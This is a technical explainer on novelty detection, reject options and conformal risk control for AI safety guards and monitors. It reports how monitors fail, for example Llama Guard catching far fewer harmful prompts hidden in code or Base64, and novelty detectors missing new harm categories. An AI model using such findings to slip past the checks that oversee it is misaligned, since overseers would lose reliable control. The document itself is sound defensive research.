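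The paper proves that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of logits. The proof doesn't help when an image of an unknown shark species has logits close to the hammerhead mean, and Bendale and Boult expect their system to accept such images. They keep the threshold on the winning probability partly for this reason. In one later method, *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) dropped the class means and distances, modelled the logits directly, and reported better results than OpenMax.

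### Simpler novelty scores

Many systems skip the extra class and compare a single novelty score with a threshold. In the table, z_k is the logit of class k, p_k is its softmax probability, h is the input's activation vector at a late layer, μ_c is the mean activation of class c, and Σ is the within-class covariance of activations.

| Score | Formula (higher means more novel) |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_k p_k |
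| Maximum logit | −max_k z_k |
| Energy | −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T), with the sum over classes and a temperature T |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_c √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | mean distance from h to its k closest training examples |

These scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a guard gives the poisoning scene from a crime novel logits of 7 for "unsafe" and 6.5 for "safe", and gives the tool call that drops a customer table 3 for "safe" and −1 for "unsafe". The larger softmax probability is 0.62 for the scene and 0.98 for the tool call, so the first score in the table marks the scene as the more novel. With T = 1, the energy is −7.47 for the scene and −3.02 for the tool call, so the energy score marks the tool call as the more novel. The energy depends mostly on how high the logits are overall, which does not affect the softmax. With two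 labels, the energy is within log 2, or 0.69, of the negative of the top logit, so the maximum logit and the energy are nearly the same score for a guard.

The energy score works only if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce low logits. Vaze and colleagues note that images from unknown classes usually have smaller activation vectors, a difference the softmax mostly hides. However, training doesn't enforce this pattern, because cross-entropy doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits either.

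Distance scores use parts of the activation that the classifier ignores. In the earlier linear probe example, the class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. The probe gives (4, 1000) the same probability as (4, 0), but its Mahalanobis distance is 500. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using vectors from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Plain distance from the mean of the safe texts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the spread in each direction, raised the AUROC to 0.94.

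A developer can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples, for instance at the 99th percentile of the scores on training data. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 1% as long as the distribution of familiar inputs doesn't change, but the developer still won't know how many unfamiliar inputs the threshold will catch.

### Training on sample outliers

The developer can also collect examples of unfamiliar inputs and train the network to treat them differently, a method known as *outlier exposure*. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, apply it to a small guard built on GPT-2, an early language model. Their training loss adds an energy term to the usual cross-entropy:

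mean of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over familiar prompts + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over outliers

The first part penalises familiar prompts whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out. With m_in at −7 and m_out at −3, a familiar prompt and an outlier at an energy of −5 each add a penalty of 4, and training pushes their energies apart. The familiar prompts were about 19,000 short safe and unsafe requests in ordinary language, and the outliers were 17,176 jailbreak prompts.

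What the network learns depends on the outliers the developer chose. When Hein and colleagues used noise as the outliers, an image network's confidence fell on house numbers but stayed high on photographs of similar objects. Jailbreak prompts could similarly teach a guard to separate strange formats from ordinary prose. The first part of the loss lowers the energy of ordinary prose in general, so a new harm described in plain English may also get a low energy. Adding more outliers helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

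### A well-trained plain classifier

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. They trained plain classifiers and two versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns a point representing "not this class" for each class. They used standard image tests and divided the classes in each into known and unknown in five different ways. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across quite different architectures on ImageNet, the correlation was weaker, at 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't.

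To check whether better training would raise both, they trained a plain network for longer, with more varied versions of each image and slightly softened labels. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the six standard tests, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.58 to 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best earlier method. With the same training, ARPL's average over the six tests was within 0.03 percentage points of the plain network's average using the maximum logit score. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods could therefore have come from better-trained classifiers.

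The paper's explanation is that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence is a better sign of an unknown class. This explanation is incomplete, because calibration on the training distribution doesn't constrain a classifier's confidence on other inputs. A vision transformer didn't follow the trend, but it had been pretrained on some of the supposedly unknown classes. Guards built from language models have the same complication, since a harm missing from their safety training may have appeared in their pretraining text.

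Open-set recognition remained difficult even for well-trained classifiers. Vaze and colleagues built harder tests, such as recognising that a bird belongs to an unknown species, and sorted the unknown species by how many features they shared with known ones. The maximum logit score had an AUROC of 0.88 for the dissimilar birds and 0.79 for the more similar ones. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 0.79 and 0.73.

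An older measure of difficulty, *openness*, depends only on the number of classes. It is 1 − √(2 × training classes/(testing classes + target classes)), or 0.13 for the test with six of ten digits. But raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while choosing unknown classes similar to the known ones lowered it by five or six. For a monitor, this suggests that a few new kinds of harmful text that closely resemble permitted text would be a bigger problem than many obviously strange ones.

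### Near-OOD and far-OOD benchmarks

OpenOOD, a widely used image benchmark, separates near-OOD and far-OOD results. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are other collections of small photographs, and the far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). That paper compares its new method with established scores, and only the new method finished in the top three on all the benchmarks.

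*RankOOD* (2025) lists results for networks trained on ImageNet photographs. These are false-positive rates at 95% detection, so lower is better.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 54.8% | 34.0% |
| OpenMax | 63.5% | 33.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.1% | 61.7% |

A system that uses the maximum softmax probability and has to catch 95% of the near-OOD photographs would therefore abstain on more than half of the familiar ones. OpenMax is slightly better than that baseline on far-OOD images and clearly worse on near-OOD ones, which fits Bendale and Boult's warning about close relatives of known classes. The near-OOD figure is an average over two datasets with very different results. The baseline's rate was 44% on one and 66% on the other, which comes from the hard ImageNet classes that Vaze and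 colleagues selected.

Mahalanobis distance does worst here, although it works well on some smaller problems. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, attribute much of its poor performance on ImageNet to the raw activations. A version that first scales every activation vector to the same length was the best of all the scores in 34% of their ImageNet comparisons, compared with 6% for the original.

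Their main study compared 22 scores on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and on vision transformers. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in the activations of a separate model. On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit were most often the best scores for near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the activations, including one that uses nearest neighbours, were best for far-OOD images. On the transformers, no score was consistently best for near-OOD images. The top scores for far-OOD images often measured how much of an activation lay outside the directions in which the training data vary. In both designs, simple softmax scores were best at finding the network's own mistakes on familiar images. An earlier study they cite, by Krumpl and colleagues, kept the architecture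 fixed and varied the training of 56 networks, and also found no score that was best throughout.

So a developer has to choose a score for each model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from the shape of a model's activations, without using any unfamiliar data. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and tested it on another. Compared with using the best single score everywhere, the shortlists reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% on near-OOD images and 80% on far-OOD images. But each shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores, and they judged it by its best-performing score, which a developer wouldn't be able to identify. On transformers and on a set of ImageNet models, random shortlists of the same size did about as well. Guards are transformers, and the study used only images, so its advice on which score to pick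 may not carry over to guards.

### A guard has only two classes

In the digit test, "unknown" is the right answer for a 7 because 7 is not one of the six known classes. But a new kind of harm still belongs to one of a guard's existing classes, "unsafe", which has no fixed list of members. Guards sometimes classify new harms correctly without any novelty score. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a guard trained without certain risk topics. In three of four cases, the guard classified prompts on those topics about as well as a version trained on all the data. Flagging such prompts as novel would have sent correct verdicts to review.

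A broad class is also hard to summarise by its mean. Suppose a guard's unsafe training texts form two tight clusters of activations, weapons requests at (4, 5) and phishing requests at (4, −5). Their mean is (4, 0), where there are no training texts. A new text with activation (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero to the unsafe class, so it looks more typical than any real weapons or phishing request. Its nearest training examples are 5 units away, so the nearest-neighbour distance would reveal the gap. Using a separate mean for each category of harm would also help, if the training data have category labels.

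OpenMax loses most of its advantage with two labels. Bendale and Boult argue that an image that fools their system must get a high logit for one class while keeping the logits of 999 others in their usual pattern. An input that fools a two-label guard has to keep only one other logit near its usual value. The published weights also prevent "unknown" from outscoring the top label when the top logit is positive. With α = 2, the weights are 1 − F/2 for the top label and 1 for the other, so the unknown class receives at most half of the top logit and can at best tie with the top label. A developer would have to change the weights or rely on the additional threshold.

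Reward models have no classes, so OpenMax and maximum softmax probability have no direct equivalent for a single response. Distance scores still apply because a reward model has activations like any other network. A later section covers an energy score adapted to reward models. None of the image benchmarks above included a reward model.

### Tests on new attacks and new harms

Unfamiliar formats have so far been the easier case for monitors. Yang and colleagues first tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 unsafe prompts. It caught 72% of them in plain form, but only 20% after an attack hid the requests in computer code and 12% after another rewrote them in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. They then tested AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector on 1,050 prompts made with ten kinds of jailbreak and 954 ordinary prompts. Mahalanobis distance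 was the best of four scores. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data, it caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply false alarms on about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts.

That is a strong result for new formats, but the sample outliers in training were also jailbreaks, so the detector had learned what outliers of this general kind look like. Length and format may also explain much of the separation, because the familiar training prompts were all under 100 characters, while several of the attacks wrap a request in a long template or in code.

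Ganguly and colleagues avoid having to choose outliers by fitting a detector to safe prompts only. They embedded about 40,000 prompts from three public instruction datasets, using three embedding models. For each new text, the detector computes four features per embedding model that describe where the text lies relative to the safe prompts. One feature records whether the text falls within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt, which extends to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour. A separate model learns which combinations of the twelve features are normal for safe texts and flags texts with other combinations. The table gives the range over two versions of this separate model.

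| Source of the harmful texts | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2–3% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful instructions) | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% |
| XSTest (short, plainly worded prompts) | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% |

The safe texts in these comparisons came from the held-out part of the instruction data, and the harmful ones from other datasets. Social media posts differ from instructions in style whether or not they are offensive, so the detector may have been recognising the source. The same problem affects the paper's test on harmful texts in 14 languages, where one version of the detector had an AUROC of about 0.98 in every language. The detector had learned from safe English prompts, and the test doesn't show whether it would accept harmless prompts in French.

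The detector failed when the harmful and safe texts came from the same source. The researchers treated the preferred responses in Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a set of human preference data, as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is about chance. They point out that the preferred responses also contain a good deal of toxic text, and that the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word. Reward models learn from this kind of data, so a novelty score can't replace a reward model's judgement of which response is better. The detector did better on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful instructions as innocent-looking questions from a learner. It separated those from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, although the attack's repeated framing may have made them easier to recognise.

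The same paper applied OpenMax and several other scores from image research to text embeddings, with poor and erratic results. OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.80 on one hate-speech dataset but 0.37 on AdvBench. An AUROC below 0.5 means OpenMax usually scored the harmful texts as more familiar than the safe ones.

Few tests appear to cover entirely new categories of harm rather than new formats. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one, using threats collected between April and June 2026 that had got past a commercial guard run by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Three were new jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. The other three were harms written in ordinary language, namely help with gambling, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and false claims about which country a territory belongs to.

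The researchers ran AdaptiveGuard's detector on all six. It never fired on either kind of misinformation, so the guard wasn't updated on them, and the guard's F1 scores stayed at 70% for physical harm and 19% for territorial claims. On gambling and the three jailbreak techniques, the detector marked between 20% and 60% of the texts as unfamiliar. Those were synthetic training texts, about half of them harmless, so the percentages aren't detection rates for real attacks. The result calls for some caution because several of the researchers work for Sangfor and were presenting a competing system. Still, the failure is what one would expect from how the detector works. Some of the territorial examples placed a false claim inside a trivial question, such as one about hot pot. Whether such a claim counts as harmful depends on the policy the guard has to enforce and can't be determined from the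 wording.

Ming and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour score for this kind of gap. The score is the average distance from a conversation to its ten closest training examples, computed with a general-purpose embedding model instead of the guard's own activations. A conversation counts as novel if its score is above the 99th percentile for the training data. The system then groups the novel conversations by similarity, and people review any group with at least 30 members. Grouping filters out isolated outliers, but because of it the system can't withhold a verdict on the first 29 requests of a new kind. The paper's main experiments measure the retrained guards, not the share of new harms that this score finds. Ming and colleagues report that, in practice, customers discover most such gaps. For example, a bank noticed that the guard was letting gambling requests through.

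## When does a reject option reduce errors?

A *reject option* is a rule that lets a classifier abstain for a stated penalty. A confidence or novelty score only ranks inputs, so a developer who uses one must also choose the threshold at which the classifier abstains, based on how harmful a wrong verdict is compared with a withheld one. Abstaining lowers the error rate among released verdicts only if the withheld verdicts are wrong more often than the released ones, so even a well-chosen threshold won't help if the ranking is unrelated to which verdicts are wrong.

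### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when d is less than 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain whenever

p < 1 − d

If the penalty for abstaining, d, is 0.1, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% sure. With two classes, the probability p of the more likely class is never below 0.5, so abstaining never lowers the expected loss if d is 0.5 or more.

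Chow set out this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) and showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. For example, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 lets through answers that are wrong about 11% of the time. If those answers make up 3% of all inputs, the share of inputs answered wrongly rises by 0.33 percentage points. Adding up such increases gives the total error rate without labels, provided the probabilities are correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that Chow's analysis assumes the distributions are fully known.

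*Knowing When to Quit* applies the same comparison while a language model is still writing. Its rule stops the model once the expected reward for finishing falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. The small model Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad maths problems. When the rule let it finish only a tenth of them, it got 64% of those right, compared with 34% under simpler rules.

### Costs for a safety monitor

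A monitor's two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Suppose a missed harm has a loss of 20, a false alarm 1 and a human review 0.5. If p is now the probability that a text is harmful, the expected loss is 20p for allowing it and 1 − p for blocking it.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Allow |
| 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Review |
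| 30% | 6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Review |
| 60% | 12 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Block |

Allowing a text has a lower expected loss than review when 20p is below 0.5, where p is the probability of harm, so the monitor should allow texts with p below 2.5%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review when 1 − p is below 0.5, so the monitor should block texts with p above 50%. It should send the rest to review. Without the review option, the boundary between allowing and blocking would be 1/21, or about 4.8%.

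These thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses a share m of the harmful texts, review costs 0.5 + 20mp. Once m exceeds 47.5%, either allowing or blocking is cheaper than review at every value of p. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands, although they were working through routine requests, not cases that a monitor had flagged as doubtful.

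The rule fails when the probability is wrong. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of tool call has a 30% chance of being harmful, but the guard estimates 0.1%. The monitor allows the call at an expected loss of 6, when the loss from review would have been 0.5. Under the guard's estimate, the expected loss from allowing the call is only 0.02, so the calculation doesn't reveal the error. Moving the lower threshold below 0.1% would catch this call, but it would also send a reviewer every familiar text that scores above the new threshold.

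*Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A guard could require more confidence to accept a "safe" label than an "unsafe" one. That would help if the guard overestimates the probability of "safe" in general, but not if it does so only for tool calls.

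*Removable Defects* (2026) restates Chow's threshold as a ratio of costs that should change with the stakes. But sometimes no threshold on the classifier's own confidence is good enough. The paper cites a 2016 proof of this by Cortes and co-authors for classifiers of a restricted form. The linear probe from earlier is a simple example, since only a separate detector could use the coordinate the probe ignores.

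### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

It is often hard to say how much worse an error is than an abstention, as with an autopilot that may hand control back to the driver, an example from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). The developer can instead set a limit on the selective risk, which is the average loss on the inputs the model answers, and have the model answer as many inputs as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares this approach with the one that sets explicit penalties for errors and abstentions.

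El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach from a limited sample. In the extreme case of zero risk, their classifier answers only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. This is simple to check for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new input to the training data, first labeled "safe" and then labeled "unsafe". If a straight boundary can separate the two classes both times, both labels fit the training data, so the classifier abstains.

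This strategy assumes that one of the candidate rules is always right, which excludes cases like the crime-novel scene that divides labellers. Under that assumption, the classifier makes no errors even on unfamiliar inputs, because the correct rule is always among those that must agree. It may lose coverage, though. With a finite set of candidate rules, coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows. But for linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero risk has to reject every input. Neural networks are far more flexible, so a guard that required unanimity would probably answer few inputs.

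Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows some errors and works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The developer supplies m labelled examples, a target error rate and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold, which takes about k = log₂ m steps. At each step, it counts the errors among the examples above the current threshold and calculates an upper bound, b, on the true error rate. If the true rate were b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be only δ/k. If b is below the target, the search tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Because the search tries several thresholds, δ is divided by k to keep the chance that any of the bounds is wrong below δ.

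Certifying a low risk takes a lot of data. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a guard would have to release 528 verdicts without error to certify a risk of 1%, and roughly ten times as many to certify 0.1%.

On CIFAR-10, the method cut a network's error rate from about 6.5% to 0.9% by withholding 21% of the answers, and guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the error rate would stay below 1%. On ImageNet, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% while answering almost 60% of the inputs, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but then every threshold gives about the same error rate, so the search can't find one that meets a lower target. The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the later inputs to come from the same distribution.

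A guarantee about the average error rate can hold even when errors become more frequent for a minority of inputs. Suppose a guard judges 950 chats with 95 errors and 50 tool calls with 25 errors. It then withholds 190 chat verdicts, 76 of them wrong, and 10 tool-call verdicts, 2 of them wrong. The overall error rate falls from 12% to 5.25%, but the error rate on tool calls rises from 50% to 57.5%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) documents this effect and calls it "an insidious failure mode", because abstention appears to work unless someone checks each group. Abstention was less harmful in models that were equally accurate on every group before abstaining.

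### Rejectors learned during training

A developer can also train the classifier and the rejector together. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built an image network with one output that predicts the class and another that decides whether to release the prediction. For a target coverage c, training minimises

selective risk + 32 × max(0, c − coverage)²

A network trained on this loss alone would focus on a share c of the examples before learning useful features. To prevent this, a third output predicts the class of every training example, and its ordinary loss makes up half of the total. The system discards this output after training.

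On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage. A similar network with ordinary training and a threshold on its softmax confidence had 1.05%. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. Each target coverage needed its own training run, and the network didn't hit the target exactly, with a target of 70% giving 77% coverage on the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by adjusting the release threshold on unlabelled images.

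That comparison changes both the classifier and the rejector, so either could explain the gain. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), Feng and co-authors separated the two by taking image networks trained with learned rejectors and using the classifier's softmax confidence, instead of the rejector, to decide when to abstain. The networks did better this way than with their learned rejectors. They concluded that the earlier gains came from training a classifier that generalises better. Vaze and colleagues found much the same for open-set methods.

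A developer can also improve the confidence score without retraining the model, as *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) does for image networks. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* proposes scores based on the margins between raw logits, because softmax scores are sensitive to the logits' scale. In a guard with two labels, switching to these scores does not change how inputs rank by confidence.

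Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, carried out a similar comparison for language models that answer factual questions. They split the risk at coverage c into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate before abstention, G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 20 answers, 15 of them wrong. That leaves 15 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 18.75%. If training also corrects four of the remaining answers, the risk falls to 13.75%, even though the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

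One study compared TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain, with thresholds on the untrained model's confidence. On average over three models and three datasets, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld had been wrong, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on the model's plain token probabilities and 84.6% for a threshold on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

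Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only for accuracy and added a separate confidence estimator afterwards. At the same coverage, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the estimator to the trained model. A guard developer could use the same method, but these experiments didn't include guards. Most risk-coverage results for guards come from work on deferral to a stronger judge.

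### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose a threshold that keeps an average loss below a target α. For a guard, let λ be the confidence needed to release a verdict. The loss on a case is 1 if the guard releases a wrong verdict and 0 if the verdict is right or withheld. Raising λ can therefore never increase the loss. Given n labelled calibration cases, the method picks the lowest λ for which

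(wrong verdicts released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 cases and a target of 2%, the guard may release at most 19 wrong verdicts on the calibration data. For other losses, the largest possible loss replaces the added 1.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α if the calibration cases and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the same cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The expectation averages over both the calibration data and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold with a true risk above 2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stronger in this respect because it limits the probability of getting such a threshold to δ.

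For the proof, suppose the developer also has the next case and its label. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases within α. The actual threshold is at least as high as λ′, because the formula counts the missing case as an error. Since the loss never rises with λ, the next case's loss at the actual threshold is no larger than its loss at λ′. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average loss over all n + 1, which is at most α.

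Distribution shift breaks only the step of the proof that uses exchangeability. Suppose the 999 calibration cases are chats and the next case is always a tool call. The average loss over all 1,000 cases stays within 2%, but the tool call contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to it. If the guard confidently mislabels 30% of tool calls, the expected loss on the next case is 30%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) and other methods covered in a later section are designed to give guarantees without exchangeability.

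### Certificates that permit too little or too much

The conformal bound in this form limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so a guard that never answers satisfies it. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, writes this risk as the share of inputs answered times the error rate among them. A guard that answers 2% of its inputs and gets them all wrong has a risk of 2%. Li therefore also requires the guard to answer a minimum share of inputs. If that minimum is half and the risk is at most 2%, at most 4% of the guard's answers can be wrong. Coarser labels can also hide errors. If a guard confuses fraud with weapons, the mistake no longer counts as an error when its only label for both is "unsafe".

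Li tested conformal abstention on language models that assign network security alerts to one of four attack techniques. The measured risk was within the target in 90.3% of the configurations, and on average the models correctly handled 83.4% of the alerts without a person. Some configurations are expected to exceed the target, because the guarantee covers only the average risk over calibration sets.

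Certifying the selective risk is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise it. In the earlier ten-case example, releasing the eight most confident verdicts gives a risk of 12.5%, while releasing only the top six gives 16.7%, because withholding cases 7 and 8 removes two correct verdicts but keeps the wrong verdict on the tool call that drops a table. The conformal proof fails when this can happen, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can then miss its target by almost any amount.

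Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, recovers a weaker guarantee from the *stability* of the threshold. If removing one calibration case moves the threshold by at most K places in the confidence ranking, the target loosens by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where E[K] is the average of K over calibration sets. With 999 cases, a target of 10% and an average K of 5, this adds 0.9 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that the error rate among released answers depends on this slack divided by coverage. A guard that answers everything would have a bound of 10.9%, but one that answers a tenth of its inputs would have a bound of 19%.

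In one example from the same paper, an earlier calibration method exceeds its target error rate even though all the data are independent draws from one distribution. That method releases as many answers as it can while the calibration data appear to meet the target. The paper's repair starts from a stricter threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it by a limited number of cases. Suppose the target is 10% and the stricter threshold releases half of the answers with a certified error rate of 6%. With 1,000 further calibration cases, the less conservative version of the repair can loosen the threshold by only 20 cases. The repair also assumes independent draws from one distribution.

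Some targets are out of reach without heavy abstention. If a classifier's error rate is μ and the target is α, the best it can do is to withhold only wrong answers, and even then it has to abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the inputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this known limit as a check before calibration. A guard that is wrong 30% of the time would have to abstain on at least 22% of its inputs to reach a 10% risk, however good its confidence score. For language models that answered questions from the NQ Open dataset, with an average error rate of 80%, the minimum was 78%.

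Kotte tried to certify the outputs of six language models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At strict targets, the simplest statistical bound certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and the best bound certified 80. The best bound works like a series of bets that the error rate is below the target. If it isn't, a starting stake of 1 has at most a 10% chance of ever growing to 10, so reaching 10 certifies the outputs with 90% confidence. For a 10% target and the largest allowed bet, a correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.05 and an error multiplies it by 0.55. Certification therefore takes at least 48 correct answers, and each error cancels the gain from about 12 of them.

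Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another. In 14 of the 16 pairings where the model's error rate on the second dataset exceeded the target, the error rate among released answers did too. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which moves the threshold after each labelled outcome, also failed in 14 of 16 at every step size tried, though it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the change was gradual over time. The method controls wrong releases as a share of all inputs, so the error rate among released answers can stay high, a loophole Li describes. The failure also calls for some caution because the printed update lowers the confidence threshold after errors, which would release more answers. The experiments may have used the opposite sign.

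A statistical test that kept checking incoming cases certified none of the 16 pairings, and it still released 65% to 97% of the answers on data where the target was achievable. But it needed the correct label for every case, including those it withheld. For a safety monitor, someone would have to check every message, whether the monitor allowed, blocked or deferred it.

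## Is an unfamiliar input the same as a likely mistake?

Guards get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right. Novelty scores still appeal to developers, partly because they can measure how far a message lies from a guard's training data without needing labels for whether the verdict was right.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Request for a phishing email, labeled unsafe | Poisoning scene for a crime novel, labeled unsafe |
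| Unfamiliar input | Tool call that looks up the weather, labeled safe | Tool call that drops a customer table, labeled safe |

A perfect novelty detector would withhold both verdicts on unfamiliar inputs (the bottom row), while a perfect error detector would withhold both wrong verdicts (the right-hand column). Suppose a guard misjudges 45 of 900 familiar chats and 40 of 100 unfamiliar tool calls. Withholding every tool-call verdict removes 40 of the 85 errors but also 60 correct verdicts, and it lowers the error rate among released verdicts from 8.5% to 5%. A perfect error detector would withhold only the 85 wrong verdicts.

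### Judging by errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. Their monitor decides whether to release a classifier's prediction, so it corresponds to a guard's selection function, not to the guard itself. They call an input *out of model scope* if the classifier gets it wrong. This depends on the classifier, so replacing a guard changes which inputs are out of scope, even if the training data stay the same.

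Errors are also easier to define than unfamiliarity. When the researchers brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It's unclear at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution, but anyone with the labels can count the network's errors at each step.

The experiments paired each of three familiar image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Testing each pairing on two networks gave 54 scenarios.

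The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the network's answers to them were always wrong, but the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed more errors when the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial, and in those cases it also discarded many correct predictions. A developer who saw only the perfect OOD score would have overestimated the system's safety.

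The 7% figure depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 familiar images wrong. If the test adds 1,000 images of new classes, the network gets all of those wrong too. A perfect OOD detector flags only the new-class images, so it misses 50 of 1,050 errors, or about 5%. With only 100 new-class images, it misses 50 of 150, or a third. When new kinds of input are rare, most errors may be on familiar ones.

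Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: maximum softmax probability, energy, a variant of each that clips unusually large activations, Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which rejects activations outside the ranges seen in training. The monitors ranked differently on catching errors than on catching OOD images. Outside-the-Box, for example, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images. When the researchers fitted its ranges only to training images that the network had classified correctly, its average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were justified barely changed. A guard's developer could do the same with training texts, although these tests covered only images.

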